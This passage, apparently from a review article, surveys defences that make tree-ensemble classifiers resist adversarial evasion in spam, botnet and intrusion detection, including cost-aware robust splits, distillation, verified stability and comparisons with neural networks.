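The hardened trees would therefore be harder to evade for an attacker who can change only a few features, but easier for one who can change many features slightly. The gain is less certain than the loss because the solver could not finish on the hardened model within a day. The researchers instead used the best evasions it found in an hour, and smaller ones may exist.

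### Putting the attacker's costs into the splits

Exact attacks are too slow to use for retraining, since computing a single evasion can take up to an hour. Researchers have instead changed how a tree chooses its thresholds. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) train trees against an attacker who has a list of possible changes, each of which uses up part of a fixed budget. At each step, the algorithm minimises the errors the tree would make under such an attack. They report that the resulting ensembles were accurate and almost unaffected by evasion on three public datasets.

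Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, avoid listing combinations of changes. The designer rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating sets how far the feature can move in that direction during training, with wider limits for cheaper changes. For each possible threshold, the algorithm then does the following:

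1. Find the training examples close enough to the threshold to cross it.
2. Place each of these on whichever side makes the split worse.
3. Calculate how well the split still separates the two categories.

It chooses the threshold with the best result in step 3. An ordinary tree skips the first two steps.

Suppose the feature is the share of a Twitter account's posts that contain a link, and six accounts have these values:

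| Account | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts with links | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Category | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Spam | Spam |

Lowering the share of messages that contain links is rated as having negligible cost, because a spammer can post more messages without links. Raising the share is rated as having low cost. Under these ratings, one of Chen and colleagues' models allows an attacker to lower the share by up to 0.12 or raise it by up to 0.06.

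One way to judge a split is by Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the two categories. It is 0 for a group with only one category and 0.5 for an even mix. The full group of six accounts has an impurity of 1 − (4/6)² − (2/6)² = 0.444. The gain from a split is the impurity before the split minus the average impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size.

An ordinary tree chooses the threshold 0.53, halfway between D and E. Both groups are then pure, so the gain is the full 0.444. But D can rise to 0.56 and E can fall to 0.44. If both cross the threshold, the left group contains A, B, C and E, with an impurity of 0.375, and the right group contains D and F, with an impurity of 0.5. The weighted average is (4 × 0.375 + 2 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.417, so the gain falls to 0.028.

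No account can cross the threshold of 0.35, because C can rise only to 0.26 and D can fall only to 0.38. The left group is pure, and the right group contains one harmless account and two spam accounts, with an impurity of 0.444. The gain is 0.444 − 0.222 = 0.222 with or without an attack.

| Threshold | Gain without attack | Worst-case gain | Correct without attack | Correct in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
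| 0.53 | 0.444 | 0.028 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.35 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The cost-aware tree therefore uses the threshold 0.35, which wrongly flags account D. This calculation assumes that harmless accounts can change their behaviour too. If only spammers could, the threshold 0.53 would also classify five of the six accounts correctly in the worst case, missing E instead of wrongly flagging D. The method lets a designer forbid changes to harmless examples, but the main experiments allowed them.

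Chen and colleagues tested boosted trees on about 423,000 tweets with links, using 25 features. They found the lowest-cost evasions with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search. Moving a feature across its full range cost 1 unit if the change was classed as negligible-cost, 2 if low-cost and 4 if medium-cost. High-cost changes were treated as impossible.

| Training | Average evasion cost | Clean accuracy | False positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
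|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 99.4% | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| Same limit for every feature (an earlier method) | 0.080 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 81.8% |
| Cost-based limits up to 0.08 | 0.099 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 96.1% |
| Cost-based limits up to 0.12 | 0.106 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 79.5% |
| Cost-based limits up to 0.32 | 0.034 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 69.1% |

The model that raised the evasion cost most, by a factor of 10.6, missed about a fifth of the spam at a 1% false positive rate. The model with slightly tighter limits is a much better compromise, since it raised the cost by a factor of 9.9 and detected 96.1% of the spam. Very wide limits were worse than moderate ones in every respect. Training with cost-based limits also did better than treating all features alike.

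Even the highest cost, 0.106 units, is small. A spammer needs to move one negligible-cost feature by about 11% of its range, compared with 1% for the ordinary trees. The costs also seem to apply at each model's default threshold, where the best model flagged over four times as many harmless tweets as the ordinary one, so some of the tenfold gain may come from being stricter with all tweets. The ordinary model also had 30 trees instead of 150, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the new splits.

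A classifier can seem more resilient because it detects almost nothing. On one dataset unrelated to security, fooling Chen and colleagues' random forest required changes almost four times as large as fooling an ordinary forest. But their forest rarely predicted the less common category, and its AUC was only 0.75.

### Training a second forest on the first one's votes

Distillation doesn't require estimating how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. In the botnet tests described earlier, it roughly doubled the average detection rate under attack, to 51.5%. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* describes training a second forest to predict the share of trees in the first that classify a connection as malicious. If 69 of 100 trees do, the connection's label becomes 0.69 instead of 1. The detector flags a connection if the second forest's prediction rounds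 to 1. The softer labels are meant to stop the second forest from drawing overly rigid boundaries.

The distilled detector did clearly better than an ordinary random forest in 759 of 810 altered datasets and similarly in the rest. Its advantage was greatest against large changes. With the two largest increases in duration, bytes and packets, it detected close to 50% of malicious connections, while the ordinary forest detected about 15%. Detection on unaltered traffic rose slightly, from 96.8% to 97.5%. Training took almost three times as long, but less than 90 seconds on average.

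The attacks, however, added the same fixed amounts to every connection regardless of how the detector responded, and nobody in the study searched for changes that would evade the distilled forest. The researchers acknowledge that others had broken distillation for neural networks, but dismiss that attack as unrealistic because it requires complete control of the detector. An attacker who can only send test inputs could still use a method like Square Attack, so the 51.5% is probably an optimistic estimate.

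### Proving that an input is safe

Each test so far uses particular inputs, and slightly different inputs might give different results. *Beyond Robustness*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, illustrates this with a single tree and two nearly identical test sets of ten inputs. The tree classifies nine of the ten inputs correctly in each set. Seven of those correct classifications withstand every permitted attack in one set, but only four do in the other, because more of its inputs happen to lie near a threshold.

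They distinguish three properties:

- A classifier is stable on an input if no permitted change alters its verdict.
- It is robust on the input if it is stable and the verdict is correct.
- It is resilient on the input if it is robust there and also stable on every neighbouring input that could have appeared in the test set instead.

This definition of "resilience" is much stricter than the general one. In the example, only four of the ten inputs in either set meet the stricter definition, so the result no longer depends on a lucky sample.

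To check stability, Calzavara and colleagues analyse the tree itself rather than the test inputs. Each feature has a range of possible changes, and changing it uses a set amount of the attacker's budget. The method follows every path through the tree and records which inputs can reach each leaf, with or without an attack, and how much of the budget is used. If the same inputs can reach two leaves with different classes, the tree is unstable on those inputs.

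The tree in their example first tests whether feature 1 is at most 10. If so, the verdict is +1 when feature 2 is at most 5, and −1 otherwise. If feature 1 is above 10, the cut-off for feature 2 is 8 instead. When an attacker can move one feature by up to 1, the unstable regions are:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | How the attacker can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Between 4 and 6 | Move feature 2 across 5 |
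| Above 10 | Between 7 and 9 | Move feature 2 across 8 |
| Between 9 and 11 | Between 5 and 8 | Move feature 1 across 10 |

Every input outside these regions is safe, whether or not it appears in a test set. An input with feature 1 at 9.5 and feature 2 at 6.5 is unsafe, because raising feature 1 to 10.5 changes its classification from −1 to +1. Moving feature 2 by 1 does not change the classification.

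For an ensemble, the number of combinations of leaves grows exponentially with the number of trees. The method therefore starts with the unstable regions of each tree, divides them into smaller pieces and discards any piece where the trees' combined vote can't change. It stops after a set number of rounds and treats the remaining pieces as unstable. The method may count some safe inputs as unsafe, but it never counts an unsafe input as safe, so its count of safe inputs is a guaranteed minimum.

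Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of shallow trees on four public datasets, none of them about security. They found that some models had scored well on robustness only because of the choice of test set.

### Trees against neural networks at a fixed false positive rate

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) used exact search on intrusion detectors and found a much more favourable result for trees. It compared a random forest and XGBoost with two neural networks on corrected CICIDS2017 data, setting every detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The simulated attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features, such as the timing and size of its own packets. It could not change the server's responses or the flags used to manage a connection.

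The table shows the lowest detection rate under any of the search attacks:

| Largest change to a typical feature | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About twofold | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| About fivefold | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

An exact search then proved that, even within the larger limit, at least 98.8% of the malicious connections tested on the forest and 99.3% of those tested on XGBoost could not be altered to evade detection, so the ZOO problem does not affect these results.

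The study suggests, but did not test, that many of the trees' thresholds involve features the attacker could not change. That would also help explain why Rajhans and Khawarey, whose attacks could change every feature, found tree ensembles so vulnerable. The studies also differ in their data, the scales they use to measure changes, and how they treat harmless inputs.

Near-duplicate records from the same attack session may have helped all the detectors. When the researchers trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the trees still led, but the detection rate within the smaller limit fell to 98.5% for the forest, 98.2% for XGBoost and 80.3% for the convolutional network.

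These detectors did worse on types of attack missing from their training data. The forest detected 76.2% of such attacks on average, XGBoost only 40.2%, and the neural networks about a quarter. The forest and XGBoost had been equally resilient to altered attacks.

### Which comparisons were fair

A fair comparison needs equally strong attacks on every model, the same false positive rate, and features that a real attacker could change. The three studies that compared tree ensembles with other models meet these conditions to different degrees:

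| Study | Attack on tree ensembles | Attack on other models | False positive rate | Changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajhans and Khawarey | Random search | Slope-following | Not fixed | All |
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Exact | Exact for some, approximate for others | Not fixed | All pixels |
| *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* | Exact and approximate | Approximate | 1% | 42 of 82 |

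Rajhans and Khawarey's results don't show whether trees or neural networks are more robust. On the phishing data, their network had an index of 0.610 under a slope-following attack, while XGBoost had 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack, which they never ran on the network. Their comparison of attacks on the same tree ensemble is much more useful.

The third study makes the fairest comparison for security. Its attacks were also unequal in strength, but a stronger attack on the neural networks could only have widened the trees' lead. The result still depends on the list of 42 features. The Android competition in the previous section is evidence against tree ensembles, since a random forest and XGBoost detected almost nothing after 25 changes. Their lower false positive rates alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

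None of the three studies tested a decision tree on its own, so they can't show whether combining trees helps. A researcher could test this by training one tree and a forest on the same features, setting both to the same false positive rate and running the exact search on each.
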